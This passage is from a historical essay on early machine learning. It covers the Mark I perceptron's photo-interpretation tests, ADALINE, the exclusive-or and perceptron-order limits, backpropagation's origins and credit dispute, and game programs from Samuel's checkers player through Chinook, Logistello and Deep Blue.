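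Simulation avoided these mechanical delays. On a computer such as the IBM 704, a weight was a stored number, a correction was an addition, and a new random network required only a different starting number. The Mark I could turn all its motors at once, while the computer had to work through the units one after another, but simulation was still far more practical for studying many networks or many problems. Resetting the Mark I for Kesler and Nagy's 65,536 problems would by itself have taken about two and a half years.

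In 1958 Rosenblatt was already testing his theory on the 704. He wrote that the simulations had confirmed all the theory's main predictions, though he left the figures for a later publication. He also reported that a simulated perceptron with fading weights had learned to separate two dissimilar classes of pattern without being told which was which. By 1961 he had qualified this result, writing that simple perceptrons generally do not sort patterns by similarity on their own, except under special and highly restrictive conditions.

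### Testing the Mark I on ships and aircraft

The most informative tests of the Mark I came from an attempt to find a use for it. In March 1961 Albert Murray, in *Perceptron Applications in Photo Interpretation*, asked whether such a machine could help people who examined large numbers of aerial photographs. It would raise an alarm whenever it found a particular kind of object, so Murray counted how often it responded to its target and how often it responded to something else.

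| Target | What the machine should have ignored | Targets found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter X | Nine other letters | 10 of 10 | 53 of 90 (59%) |
| Cross | Circle, square, triangle, lines, dots | 78 of 78 | 33 of 200 (17%) |
| Circle | Cross, square, triangle, lines, dots | 79 of 79 | 57 of 199 (29%) |
| Ship in clutter | Clutter without a ship | 20 of 24 (83%) | 3 of 24 (12%) |
| Aircraft in a revetment | Aircraft alone, empty revetment, other airfield structures | 11 of 12 (92%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |

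In the first test, the letters appeared upright and at one size, but anywhere in the field of view. The machine responded to every X, but also to more than half of the other letters, so its success with X means little. It mistook E and O for X all ten times, and K only once, although K looks more like an X to a person. The errors with simple shapes are easier to understand. The machine trained on circles responded to 17 of 24 squares, as might be expected if it relied on overlapping area.

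Murray tried two ways to reduce false alarms. The first was to show each pattern in four positions and combine the responses. For the cross, this cut false alarms from 27% to 3% in one experiment, and the machine still found all six crosses. For the circle, false alarms fell only from 47% to 33%, and the machine missed two of the six circles. The second way was to train the machine on some shapes it should ignore. With a single look at each pattern, this lowered false alarms for circles to about 20%, but the machine now found only 9 of 12 circles. When a cross appeared with a second shape, the share of crosses it found on a single look fell from 93% to 65%. Murray thought further rounds of training might have prevented most of this loss.

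The ship and the aircraft came from real aerial photographs, but the machine never saw the photographs themselves. It had only 400 points, each either on or off, with no shades of grey. An ordinary photograph became, in Murray's words, "an unintelligible hodgepodge of black spots". He therefore worked from tracings of the objects, with the outlines filled in to make solid black silhouettes, and copied these onto slides. For the ship, a second projector added a background of irregular lines or dots to imitate glare on the sea. (A revetment is a protective wall around a parked aircraft.)

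So a person had already found each object, separated it from its surroundings and drawn its shape before the machine began. The tests also used the same silhouette for training and testing, always upright but in different positions. They measured whether the machine could recognise one known shape wherever it appeared, not whether it could recognise ships. For the ship test, Murray used only half of the Mark I. There were also few trials. If the 12 with the aircraft were independent, 11 successes are compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 65% to 98%.

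Even taken at face value, the ship results would have been of limited use for Murray's intended job of searching through mostly uninteresting pictures. If 10 pictures in every 1,000 contained a ship, a machine with these rates would find about 8 of them and raise roughly 120 false alarms. People could still skip most of the pictures, but they would miss about two ships.

In another experiment, Murray trained the machine on a pattern without a fixed outline, a regular grid of dots like a field of oil storage tanks seen from above, in many positions and at many angles. It then recognised all 20 test pictures at the original size, but only 40% when he shrank the grid to 0.6 of that size and 20% when he put it on a background of lines.

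Murray considered the coarse input a defect of this particular machine that engineers could easily fix. He expected sharper pictures to raise a much harder problem, because a machine would then have to work out which parts belonged to one object and where that object ended. A simple perceptron had no means of doing this. He proposed adding mechanisms to detect edges, straight lines and other properties before the machine classified anything.

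### What the newspapers promised

On 13 July 1958 the *New York Times* ran the headline "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself", as Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning, Massive Computers Said George Harrison* recounts, and Rosenblatt told the paper that his machine would "grow wiser as it gains experience". An Oklahoma newspaper called it a "Frankenstein Monster". A poem from punctum books, assembled from pieces of a 1958 report, "New Navy Device Learns by Doing", includes the phrases "walk, talk, see, write" and "conscious of their existence", though the fragments do not make clear who predicted what. Tests over the next few years showed nothing close to such abilities, and in 1961 the Mark I could usually find a silhouette of a ship.

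Rosenblatt blamed the press for some of the scientists' hostility to his work, and compared the reporters to "a pack of happy bloodhounds". He also blamed the lack of mathematical rigour in his own early reports and a misunderstanding of his purpose. He insisted that the perceptron was "first and foremost a brain model", valuable for showing what physical conditions could give rise to perception and memory. Engineers were welcome to use the principles, but he did not want the programme judged as an attempt to invent a recognition machine.

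This defence is partly fair. The theorem and the simulations did belong to a theory of learning, and Murray tested the Mark I on a task that nobody had designed it for. But little biological evidence supported the perceptron as a model of the brain, and Rosenblatt made large claims for it. In the 1958 paper he called his theory the first completed bridge between biophysics and psychology.

The part that learned was also very simple. Kilian Weinberger, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Smithsonian magazine that the perceptron imitated a single neuron. The Mark I had hundreds of units, but each response unit was a single artificial neuron with adjustable weights, and the association units that fed into it never changed. The magazine also describes film from the mid-1960s in which a researcher trains the machine to distinguish men from women by telling it whether each answer is right or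 wrong. The machine classifies George Harrison of the Beatles as a woman, apparently because of his hair.

Rosenblatt stated the limits more clearly than the newspapers did. In the published edition of *Principles of Neurodynamics*, Rosenblatt (1962) named two main deficiencies of three-layer perceptrons: they were poor at generalising to new patterns or situations, and they could not break down a complicated scene into simpler parts. He had identified a related weakness in the 1958 paper, submitted in April before the headlines appeared. A perceptron could learn to name the colour of an object on the left and the shape of an object on the right, but he wrote that it would generally find relationships between objects too difficult, as in the instruction "Name the object left of the square". He thought this would require a system "more advanced in principle".

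## The limits of one-layer networks and the way past them, 1960 to 1986

The perceptron's main rival was ADALINE, short for "adaptive linear", a single artificial neuron in a box about the size of a lunch pail. The Stanford engineer Bernard Widrow and his student Marcian Hoff built it. *Adaptive Switching Circuits* (Widrow and Hoff, 1960) describes a 4-by-4 array of switches that supplied 16 inputs, each +1 or −1. A 17th input was always +1, so its weight worked as an adjustable threshold. The operator read the weighted sum on a meter and changed the 17 weights by hand.

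### The least-mean-squares rule

The perceptron rule changes the weights only when the answer is wrong. ADALINE's rule looks at the sum s before the neuron turns it into +1 or −1, and compares it with the desired output d:

e = d − s

change in wᵢ = α × e × xᵢ / n

Here n is the number of weights and α sets how much of the error e each correction removes. Suppose three inputs are +1, +1 and −1, the weights are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the desired output is +1. The sum is 0.4. A perceptron would not change the weights, because the sum is positive and so its output is already correct. ADALINE has an error of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. With α = 1, each weight changes by 0.2, so the new weights are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.1 and the new sum is 1.

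The rule is called "least mean squares" because it reduces the average of e² over the training patterns. Plotted against the weights, this average forms a bowl with a single lowest point. The slope of e² with respect to the weight wᵢ is −2exᵢ, so each correction moves the weights downhill for the current pattern without a separate measurement of the slope. Widrow and Lehr (1990) recall in *30 Years of Adaptive Neural Networks* that the rule had existed for several months before anyone noticed this.

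The perceptron rule is guaranteed to find weights that get every pattern right if such weights exist. Least mean squares has no such guarantee and may settle on weights that get a few patterns wrong. When no perfect weights exist, least mean squares still reaches a reasonable compromise, whereas the perceptron rule often ends up with poor weights.

Widrow and Hoff also worked out how many examples a neuron needs. They made 100 noisy 3-by-3 pictures of the letters X, T, C and J, with errors in 10% of the positions. After long training on all 100, ADALINE still got 12 wrong. When they trained it on only ten pictures picked at random, it got 25, 19, 20 and 28 of the 100 wrong in four trials. Their theory predicted that errors would rise by a fraction equal to the number of weights divided by the number of training patterns, here 10/10 or 100%. The average rise was 92%, which is impressive agreement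 for four trials, although each test included the ten pictures used in training. As a rule of thumb, they proposed using several times as many training patterns as there are inputs.

Arthur Samuel's checkers program stored positions it had already evaluated, but could reuse those evaluations only when an identical position came up. Widrow and Hoff suggested that a trained classifier could recognise similar positions, so that the program would need far less experience and storage. Widrow later built a learner that played blackjack.

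### Why neither rule could train a hidden layer

In 1960 Widrow and Hoff expected networks of ADALINEs to be no harder to train than a single one, but they turned out to be much harder. Widrow's group built a network called MADALINE, for "many ADALINEs", in which several neurons received the same picture and a fixed device combined their outputs, for example by majority vote. If three of five neurons output −1 when the correct answer was +1, the training procedure picked the one of those three whose sum was closest to zero, since it needed the smallest change, and adjusted its weights towards +1.

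This worked because the designers knew what the second layer did with each vote. When the second layer also has to learn, the right output for a hidden neuron depends on weights that are still changing. Both the perceptron rule and least mean squares need a desired output for every neuron they train, and the training examples give one only for the last layer.

The step from −1 to +1 caused another difficulty. Least mean squares avoids it in a single neuron by measuring the error before the step. In a network, however, the next layer receives the output after the step, so the error usually has no slope that can be used to adjust the hidden weights.

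*Neural networks, 1900*, a lecture on the history of the field (Liu, 2024), describes three groups that tried and failed to train networks with several layers in the 1960s. Rosenblatt experimented with sending errors backwards through a network and with neurons whose output varied continuously, but he never used the slope of the error. Nils Nilsson remembered Charles Rosen, who led his group at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), trying scheme after scheme by hand on pads of paper. Widrow's group never found a rule for adapting both layers, and Widrow said in 1994 that the method that eventually adapted both seemed "almost miraculous" to him.

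### Exclusive-or

The simplest task that requires a hidden layer is exclusive-or, in which the output should be 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A single threshold neuron with weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold θ would have to satisfy four conditions:

| x₁ | x₂ | Correct output | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ θ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w₁ > θ |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | w₂ > θ |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ |

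Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. The first condition requires that θ is not negative, so 2θ is at least θ, and therefore w₁ + w₂ > θ. This contradicts the fourth condition, so no such weights exist and no training method can find them.

Two hidden neurons are enough to solve the problem:

h₁ = 1 if x₁ + x₂ > 0.5 (at least one input is on)

h₂ = 1 if x₁ + x₂ > 1.5 (both inputs are on)

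output = 1 if h₁ − h₂ > 0.5

When only one input is on, h₁ is 1 and h₂ is 0, so the output is 1. When both are on, the hidden neurons cancel each other out and the output is 0. When neither is on, h₁, h₂ and the output are all 0.

A single neuron can compute 14 of the 16 possible functions of two on-off inputs, all but exclusive-or and its opposite. With four inputs it can compute only 1,882 of 65,536, and the share keeps shrinking as inputs are added. Widrow and Hoff knew this in 1960, and thought the functions a neuron can compute were still a useful class. Widrow and Lehr go further and see an advantage in the restriction. A neuron that could fit any set of answers could fit the training patterns without picking up any regularity in them, so its success on those patterns would be no reason to expect it to classify new ones correctly.

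### What Minsky and Papert proved

Marvin Minsky, who had built SNARC, and the mathematician Seymour Papert studied these limits on a larger scale in *Perceptrons* (1969). They generalised Rosenblatt's design by replacing his association units with any set of tests on a picture. The machine still compares a weighted total of the test results with a threshold. Their theorems allow the weights to take any values, so the results apply however the machine learns.

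If the tests were unrestricted, a single test could compute the whole answer, and there would be no limits to prove. Minsky and Papert therefore limited how many points of the picture each test could examine, and called the largest number examined by any one test the perceptron's order. Some properties, such as convexity, need only a low order. A shape is convex unless it contains two points with a gap somewhere on the straight line between them, so tests on three points at a time are enough.

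Parity, the task of saying whether the number of black points is even or odd, needs the highest order possible. Exclusive-or is the version with two points. Moving the black points around does not change parity, so if a perceptron computes parity on n points, averaging its weights over every rearrangement of the points gives a total that depends only on m, the number of black points. If each test depends on at most k points, this total is a polynomial in m of degree at most k. As m goes from 0 to n, the right answer changes n times, so the polynomial must cross the threshold n times. A polynomial of degree k can do so at most k times, so k must be at least n, and some test must depend on every point. Each association unit in the Mark I had at most 30 connections to a grid of 400 points, so no setting of the machine's weights could have computed the parity of the whole grid.

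The other well-known result concerns connectedness, or whether a figure is in one piece. Minsky and Papert first proved it for perceptrons whose tests each cover only a small area. One example is a figure with three long parallel bars and a short link at each end that joins the middle bar to either the top or the bottom one. If both links go to the top bar, the bottom bar is separate. Moving either link down connects all three bars, but moving both leaves the top bar separate.

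Suppose moving the left link changes the perceptron's total by a, and moving the right link changes it by b. Each change alone must raise the total from below the threshold to above it, so a and b are both positive. No test covers both ends of the bars, so moving both links raises the total by a + b, which also puts it above the threshold. The perceptron therefore outputs "connected" when the figure is in two pieces. This is the same contradiction as for exclusive-or, with the two links as the inputs.

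The limit also applies to tests on points scattered anywhere in the picture. Mycielski (1972), in *Book Reviews*, summarises the theorem that, on an n-by-n grid, the order needed to recognise connectedness grows at least in proportion to n. He also describes a stronger result by Michael Paterson. If a perceptron of limited order ignores stretching and bending, it can respond only to the number of pieces minus the number of holes. It therefore cannot tell one solid disc (1 − 0) from a disc and a separate ring (2 − 1).

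None of these theorems rules out networks with a trained hidden layer. Such a network can easily compute parity if each hidden neuron is connected to every point. The first hidden neuron fires if at least one point is black, the second if at least two are, and so on, and their connections to the output neuron have alternating weights of +1 and −1. The weighted sum is 1 when the number of black points is odd and 0 when it is even. For the Mark I's grid, this would take 400 hidden neurons with 400 connections each, which would have been a lot of wiring in 1969 but possible.

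Minsky and Papert knew about such networks, and included a type in which each test is a threshold neuron connected to the whole picture, but they proved little about them. In the final chapter they gave their opinion that extending perceptrons to more layers would be "sterile", and called for research to confirm or reject it. The opinion later proved wrong. Mycielski disagreed with their general outlook as early as 1972, pointing out that no known law prevents a large but simply described mechanism from being as intelligent as a person.

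### Why research on neural networks declined

Researchers in the 1960s knew that a single neuron could not compute exclusive-or. Engineers were designing multilayer networks by hand, and all three groups mentioned above were trying to train them. In the usual story, which Liu calls a myth, *Perceptrons* showed that neural networks could not compute exclusive-or, and funding and interest collapsed until researchers discovered multilayer networks in the 1980s.

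The book did matter, though. It dismissed most earlier writing on perceptrons as "without scientific value", and Minsky later said that it had stopped such work. In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) admitted to "some hostility" behind the research and said that he and Minsky had believed work on perceptrons was wasting money and effort, but he denied that they had meant to kill the field. By his account, more than half of the book was about what perceptrons could do, and other researchers treated a study of one simple class of machines as a verdict on all neural networks.

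The sociologist Mikel Olazaran made the most thorough study of the episode, based on interviews in the United States in 1989 and letters from participants. In *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, Olazaran (1991) argued that the controversy closed in the late 1960s through a social process, in which one of several possible readings of the mathematical results became the official version. In a later article, Olazaran connected that version with the rise of symbolic AI, which built programs that manipulate symbols according to explicit rules. Symbolic AI was becoming an established field, with its own leaders and means of distributing money, and the belief that neural networks had failed helped to justify it.

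Timing supports part of this account. SRI's neural network project ended in 1967, and the group moved to AI based on logic. Widrow's laboratory turned to signal processing after failing to train several layers, and its least mean squares algorithm was later used successfully in modems and to remove echoes from long-distance telephone calls. Both groups knew independently of the 1969 book that multilayer training was stuck. But Minsky and Papert had been circulating drafts and arguing with Rosenblatt in public for years before publication, so the dates do not rule out their influence. Rosenblatt, the perceptron's best-known advocate, died in 1971.

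Olazaran's conclusion also partly reflects his method. He adopted from other sociologists the principle that a theory's technical superiority results from winning a controversy and so cannot explain the victory. A study that starts from this principle is bound to find a social explanation. But there was also a technical obstacle, which was that nobody could train a hidden layer. In *A Sociological History of the Neural Network Controversy*, Olazaran (1993) called this a "reverse salient", a lagging part that holds back a whole advance. Funding and rivalry help explain why so few people kept looking for a way to train hidden layers, and why many came to believe it was impossible.

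### Backpropagation

The solution was to replace the step with a smooth curve and use calculus to find out how much each weight contributes to the error. A common choice of curve is

σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

which rises gradually from 0 to 1. If the neuron's output is y, the slope of this curve is y(1 − y).

Take the smallest possible network with a hidden layer. One input x feeds one hidden neuron through a weight u, and the hidden neuron feeds one output neuron through a weight v. Let x = 1, u = 0.5 and v = −1, and let the correct output be 1. The forward pass gives

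h = σ(0.5 × 1) = 0.622

y = σ(−1 × 0.622) = 0.349

The output is too low by 0.651. The method now works backwards. The error signal of the output neuron is its error multiplied by the slope of its curve:

δ_out = 0.651 × 0.349 × 0.651 = 0.148

The hidden neuron has no correct answer of its own, so it gets its error signal from the output neuron, through the weight that connects them:

δ_hidden = δ_out × v × h(1 − h) = 0.148 × (−1) × 0.235 = −0.035

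The minus sign means that the hidden neuron's output should fall. It pushes the final output down, because v is negative, and the final output is already too low. Each weight then changes by the error signal of the neuron it feeds, multiplied by the number that passed through it and by a learning rate, here 1:

new v = −1 + 0.148 × 0.622 = −0.908

new u = 0.5 + (−0.035) × 1 = 0.465

With these weights the output rises from 0.349 to 0.364, a small step toward the target. In this method, called backpropagation, a hidden neuron that feeds several others adds up the signals that come back from all of them. With more layers, the same calculation repeats from each layer to the one before.

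Backpropagation is also efficient. For the 6,500-weight chess network described at the start, it finds every slope in a single backward pass, which takes about as much computation as running the network forwards. Nudging each weight separately to see how the error changes would take 6,500 extra runs for every correction.

Backpropagation does not work with the old step neurons. A step is flat everywhere except at the jump, so its slope is zero and every error signal that passes through it vanishes. Winter and Widrow, in *MADALINE RULE II*, gave this as the reason why networks of ADALINEs needed a different training method. Backpropagation also lacks the perceptron rule's guarantee, because the error of a multilayer network can have many valleys and training may stop in one that is not the deepest. The starting weights must also differ, because two hidden neurons that begin with identical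 weights receive identical corrections and remain copies of each other.

One early network learned exclusive-or, but Papert pointed out that it took 2,232 presentations, an average of 558 for each of the four possible inputs. He asked whether people should be more impressed by its success or its slowness, and he thought researchers were greatly exaggerating the power of the new networks.

A much larger test came in 1986 with NETtalk, a network that learned to read English text aloud. Widrow and Lehr describe how Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg gave it seven characters at a time and trained it to produce the sound of the middle one. It had 80 hidden neurons and, judging by its layer sizes, about 18,000 weights. During training it babbled at first, then applied general rules of pronunciation too widely, and finally learned the exceptions. After roughly 50 passes through a 1,024-word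 transcript, it could pronounce text it had not seen before.

### The dispute over credit

Several people discovered backpropagation independently. The Finnish mathematician Seppo Linnainmaa set out the general calculation in his 1970 master's thesis at the University of Helsinki to trace how rounding errors build up in a computation, but he did not apply it to neural networks. Paul Werbos developed it for networks at Harvard in the early 1970s and included it in his 1974 doctoral thesis, which hardly anyone read. Liu recounts that Werbos had asked Minsky for support, and that Minsky called his model crazy because everybody knew a neuron was either on or off. David Parker rediscovered the method in 1982 and published a report on it in 1985.

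The psychologist David Rumelhart also rediscovered backpropagation in 1982 and told Geoffrey Hinton, who resisted the idea for three years. Hinton expected the method to get stuck in poor solutions, and preferred a different kind of network that he had helped to invent. When he tried backpropagation, he trained a network to pass eight patterns through three hidden neurons and reproduce them as output. The weights looked so strange that he thought the method had failed, until he noticed that the error was zero. Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams published their account in 1986, and this was the version that spread.

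Many people have since credited Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams with inventing backpropagation. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has objected for years that this slights Linnainmaa and other predecessors. Widrow and Lehr trace the underlying idea to the calculus of variations, centuries before anyone applied it to neural networks, and note that engineers had used such methods widely in control theory since the 1960s. On this evidence, Linnainmaa has a strong claim to the general algorithm and Werbos to its use in neural networks. Widrow and Lehr credit Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams with making it widely known, largely because they explained it so clearly.

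## Checkers and chess programs without neural networks, 1950 to 1997

The first programs to beat human champions at checkers and chess had no neural networks. They followed the plan that Shannon published in 1950, searching ahead and scoring the positions they reached with an evaluation function that people had largely designed.

Shannon described two ways to search. A type A program examines every move to the same depth. A type B program examines only promising moves but follows forcing lines further. Shannon proposed a function g(P) to decide when a type B program could stop. It would equal 1 if the position P was too unsettled to evaluate, for instance because a pawn was attacking a rook, and 0 if it was quiet. The program would continue until g(P) was 0, but for at least two moves and no more than about ten. Another function, h(P, M), would score how much the move M was worth examining.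 Checks and captures would score highly even if they seemed to lose a piece. The required score would rise with depth, so the program would consider fewer moves as it looked further ahead.

Shannon preferred type B, but the first programs of either type were weak. According to a timeline in UC Irvine's *ICS 180A, Spring 1997* (1997), Alan Turing simulated a type B program by hand, and it lost to a weak player. A type A program at Los Alamos played a simplified game on a 6-by-6 board. It beat weak players and took 12 minutes to look four plies ahead (a ply is one move by one player). A type B program on an IBM 704 played the full game like a passable amateur, searching to the same depth in 8 minutes. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Claude Shannon*, type B remained the more popular design until the 1970s, when faster computers and better algorithms made type A programs stronger.

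### Samuel's checkers program

Shannon had left open the problem of how a program could improve without a person rewriting it. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, took up this problem using checkers, because its simpler rules let him concentrate on learning. He finished his first learning program in 1955 and demonstrated it on television in February 1956. He published a full account in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959).

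Samuel's checkers program usually looked at least three plies ahead, and further if captures were pending, up to a limit of 20. It then scored each position with a weighted sum. The most important term was the difference in pieces, with a king worth one and a half ordinary men. Samuel fixed the weight of this term himself because it defined the program's goal. If the weight had had the opposite sign, the program would have learned to give its pieces away. The sum also included 16 other terms from a list of 38, which measured features such as how freely each side could move.

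Arthur Samuel's checkers program learned in two ways, one of which was rote memory. It stored positions from its games along with the values its search had found for them. When a later three-ply search ended at a stored position, the program used the stored value, which already took account of three more plies. This effectively extended the search to six plies, and the program could store the new result in turn.

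With two kings against one, almost every move leads to a position that is still won, so Samuel's checkers program unexpectedly had no basis for choosing moves that made progress. Samuel made it reduce the size of a position's value slightly for each ply of distance, so that it chose quick wins and slow losses. The program also deleted positions that it had not used for a long time. With about 53,000 positions in memory, it opened well and recognised many won and lost endings, but its middle game had hardly improved. Samuel called it a better-than-average novice and estimated that a significantly better middle game would take at least 20 times as many positions.

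### Learning the weights from play

The other way of learning adjusted the weights. Samuel had the program play against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Beta's weights stayed the same throughout a game, while Alpha's could change after every move. At each turn, Alpha used a search to value the current position, then subtracted the value it had given the position at its previous turn. Samuel called the difference delta. If the earlier value was +2 and the new one was +6, delta was +4. The earlier value had probably been too low, so terms that had counted in Alpha's favour should have more weight and those that had counted against it should have less.

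The program used this correction indirectly. For each term, it kept a running measure, between −1 and +1, of how well the sign of the term's contribution agreed with the sign of delta. The term with the strongest agreement got the largest weight, and the program scaled the others relative to it. It regularly replaced the least useful term with one from the reserve list. If Alpha won, Beta copied Alpha's weights. After Alpha had lost about three times, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero to try to get it out of a dead end.

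Like Shannon's formula, Samuel's evaluation function has the form of a single artificial neuron. Some of its terms were logical combinations of two others, much like the outputs of a perceptron's association units, except that people designed the combinations rather than choosing the connections at random.

Samuel's learning rule is close to that of ADALINE, whose operator supplied the desired output. Nobody could supply correct values for checkers positions, so Samuel's program used its own later estimate, which was better informed because it came from a search. Such a rule could reward a useless evaluation function, such as one that counted the squares on the board, because its earlier and later values would always agree. Samuel pointed out that the fixed piece term prevented this.

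In the first test series, of 28 games, Alpha won 16 and lost 12. Learning was fast but erratic. At least 20 different terms held the largest weight at some point, and two of them lost first place and later regained it with the opposite sign. Samuel then made the program introduce new terms less often and react less strongly when an opponent's mistake had improved its position. In the next 28 games, Alpha won 18, drew 6 and lost 4, and the weights were much more stable. These scores show progress against another version of the same program, but they are weak evidence of its overall strength. By the end of the first series, human opponents described it as better than average, but it still had not learned to win with two kings against one in a corner, which the rote program could do.

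In 1959, Samuel reported that a program could learn in 8 or 10 hours to play better checkers than the person who wrote it. The result was remarkable for its time, but the standard of play was modest, since Samuel was, as he wrote in a later paper, not a very good checkers player.

### What Samuel wrote about neural networks

Samuel explained why he did not use a neural network. In what he called the "Neural-Net Approach", a randomly connected network would learn through reward and punishment. He thought this should eventually produce general-purpose learning machines, but that practical devices were a long way off because the networks people could build or simulate were much smaller than those of animals.

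Samuel's approach was to build the equivalent of a highly organised network, designed to learn only certain things. Someone would have to reprogram it for each new task, but it was "much more efficient" and would work on existing computers. In a footnote, he recalled that McCulloch had compared the digital computer to the nervous system of a flatworm. He wrote that extending the comparison to the random networks of Farley and Clark, Rochester's group and Rosenblatt would be "unfair to the worm", because a worm's nervous system is quite highly organised.

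He was right about the machines of his time. In 1961 the Mark I perceptron was still mistaking other letters for X, while Samuel's program was playing whole games against people. But the program could learn only with the terms on his list. Samuel wanted it to invent its own terms and never found a satisfactory way to make it do so.

### One famous win and several losses

In 1962 the program beat Robert Nealey, whom IBM's *The games that helped AI evolve* calls a "self-described" checkers master, though other players ranked him lower. The game was close to a draw until Nealey made a bad move, 32–27 in checkers notation. According to the programming blog brainwagon, the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer found that his program Chinook could prove the move loses, using an 11-ply search and a database of endings. The mistake was not obvious, though, since the blogger's own checkers program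 chose the same move after searching 18 plies.

A single win depends heavily on one such mistake. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* calls the program's win a historic event but adds that people exaggerated it over time, until many believed that checkers was a solved game. Stronger opponents soon beat the program. In 1965, world champion W. F. Hellman won all four games he played against it by mail and drew a hurried one across the board, according to Samuel's 1967 paper *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*. The Pacific Coast champion, K. D. Hanson, beat later versions twice.

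By then the program was learning from books of master games, and its weights for the Hellman match came from about 150,000 book positions. Samuel thought that the weighted sum was one of the program's main defects. Each term adds the same amount whatever else is on the board, although a feature that helps in one position may not help, or may even hurt, in another. He replaced the sum with "signature tables". Each table covered a small group of terms, with each term reduced to a few possible values, and stored a learned score for every combination. Five terms with three values each would need 3⁵ = 243 entries. The scores from these tables were the inputs to further tables, in three levels. The design was layered, but it used lookup tables rather than artificial neurons.

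Samuel tested the weighted sum and the signature tables by how highly each rated the book's move compared with the other legal moves, almost always without looking further ahead. On a scale from −1 to +1, the weighted sum reached 0.26 and the signature tables reached 0.48 after about 180,000 book moves. The tables rated the book's move above all others 38% of the time. The program still did not reach master level. In a draft epilogue, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1980), Samuel wrote that his hopes for the tables "were never realized". Even players below master level found ways to lead the program into positions it played very badly.

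### Alpha-beta pruning

Samuel's work on search lasted better. His 1967 paper explains alpha-beta pruning, a way of skipping parts of the tree that cannot affect the choice of move. (The computer scientist John McCarthy named it, and the name has nothing to do with the players Alpha and Beta.)

In the earlier minimax tree with nine final positions, move A is worth +1 to White. The first reply to B gives +9 and the second gives −7. Black can hold White to −7 or less after B, which is worse than A, so the program can skip the third reply. The first reply to C gives 0, which is also less than +1, so the program can skip the other two. It evaluates six positions instead of nine and still chooses A.

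The savings from alpha-beta pruning grow rapidly with depth. Samuel considered a game with eight moves in each position. Looking 10 plies ahead would mean evaluating about a billion positions, which would take over 1,000 hours on his computer. If the program always tried the best move first, pruning would reduce this to about 66,000 positions and five minutes. No program can always do so, because finding the best move is the purpose of the search, but Samuel found that the method could easily cut the work by a factor of a thousand or more in real games.

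### Chinook and the solution of checkers

Schaeffer and his colleagues at the University of Alberta began work on Chinook in 1989. It combined a deep alpha-beta search with a hand-tuned evaluation function. The team also built databases of endings, working backwards from finished games to find the exact result of every position. The first database covered all 7 million positions with up to four pieces, and by the mid-1990s the databases covered all 444 billion with up to eight, according to the University of Alberta's *Project Milestones*. Whenever the search reached one of these positions, Chinook could use the exact result instead of an estimate.

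Chinook's main opponent was Marion Tinsley, who had lost only a handful of games in forty years. In one early game, Chinook's tenth move was a losing mistake, but its search, which looked 20 moves ahead, showed it with an advantage. Tinsley later said that by his next turn he had seen that he was winning. Chinook would have had to search 60 moves ahead to detect the loss.

Tinsley beat Chinook in their 1992 world championship match, with four wins, two losses and 33 draws. They met again in Boston in August 1994. Schaeffer (2019) recalled that after six draws in a 20-game match, Tinsley said, "I resign the match and the title to Chinook." He was ill, and died the following year. Chinook became the first program to win a human world championship in any game, but it had not won a game against Tinsley in that match. Its later results were better evidence of superhuman play. It defended the title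 and then, in 1996, finished far ahead of the strongest players in the US championship.

On 29 April 2007 the University of Alberta team announced that it had solved checkers. It had proved that the game, played from the starting position, is a draw if neither side makes a mistake, which no number of match victories could show. Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions, but the team did not have to examine them all. To show that a player can always draw, it needed to find only one safe reply to each of the opponent's moves and follow every resulting line until it reached the database of endings.

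### Logistello

In August 1997 Michael Buro's program Logistello played a match against Takeshi Murakami, the world champion at Othello, a game in which players capture discs by trapping them between their own. Logistello won all six games. If the two had been equally strong and no games could be drawn, Logistello would have had a 1 in 64 chance of doing so.

Logistello searched with alpha-beta pruning, and much of its evaluation function was learned. Buro picked out groups of squares, such as edges, diagonals and corners, and gave the program a table with a value for each arrangement of discs in a group. He set these values by statistical fitting to far more positions than anyone could have rated by hand. To evaluate a position, the program added up the values that applied to it. As in Samuel's first program, a person chose the features, and the evaluation was a single sum with no hidden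 layer.

### How Deep Blue worked

Deep Blue grew out of a student project that Feng-hsiung Hsu began at Carnegie Mellon University in 1985 and continued at IBM. In *Deep Blue* (2002), Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Hsu, the machine's three main designers, described the 1997 version as an IBM RS/6000 SP supercomputer with 30 nodes and 480 chess chips, 16 per node. Each chip could generate moves, search the last few plies and evaluate positions in hardware. In *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (1999), Hsu put each chip's speed at 2 to 2.5 million positions per second.

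At that rate, 480 chips could examine about a billion positions per second. The whole machine was much slower, because an alpha-beta search is hard to divide among many processors. One processor's result can make another's work unnecessary, and some processors have to wait. The team's slides for the Hot Chips conference give an average of 200 million positions per second. The 2002 paper reports about 126 million for the longer searches in the 1997 match.

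One node controlled the search. It examined the first few plies and divided the resulting positions among the other nodes, which searched further before passing positions to their chips. In three minutes, Deep Blue typically searched every line about 12 plies deep, except those ruled out by alpha-beta pruning. It searched forcing lines much further, sometimes beyond 30 plies. For example, if one move was clearly better than the alternatives, the program searched it more deeply, because a hidden flaw matters more when there is no other good move. Each side also built up "credit" for forcing moves, which the program used to search deeper. This system limited how much time it could put into any one line. Deep Blue combined Shannon's two strategies, with a type A search of all moves and type B extensions of the critical ones.

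Deep Blue's evaluation function could recognise about 8,000 features, from the value of a piece on a particular square to the safety of the king. The team created most of these and set their values by hand, with some help from automatic tuning and from the grandmaster Joel Benjamin. According to the Hot Chips slides, they aimed to include every evaluation term from chess books, along with terms to counter every known weakness of computer players. They treated the speed of the chips as secondary, although speed had increased by a factor of 4,000 since 1985, according to *So IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov*, a July 1997 article in *BYTE* magazine.

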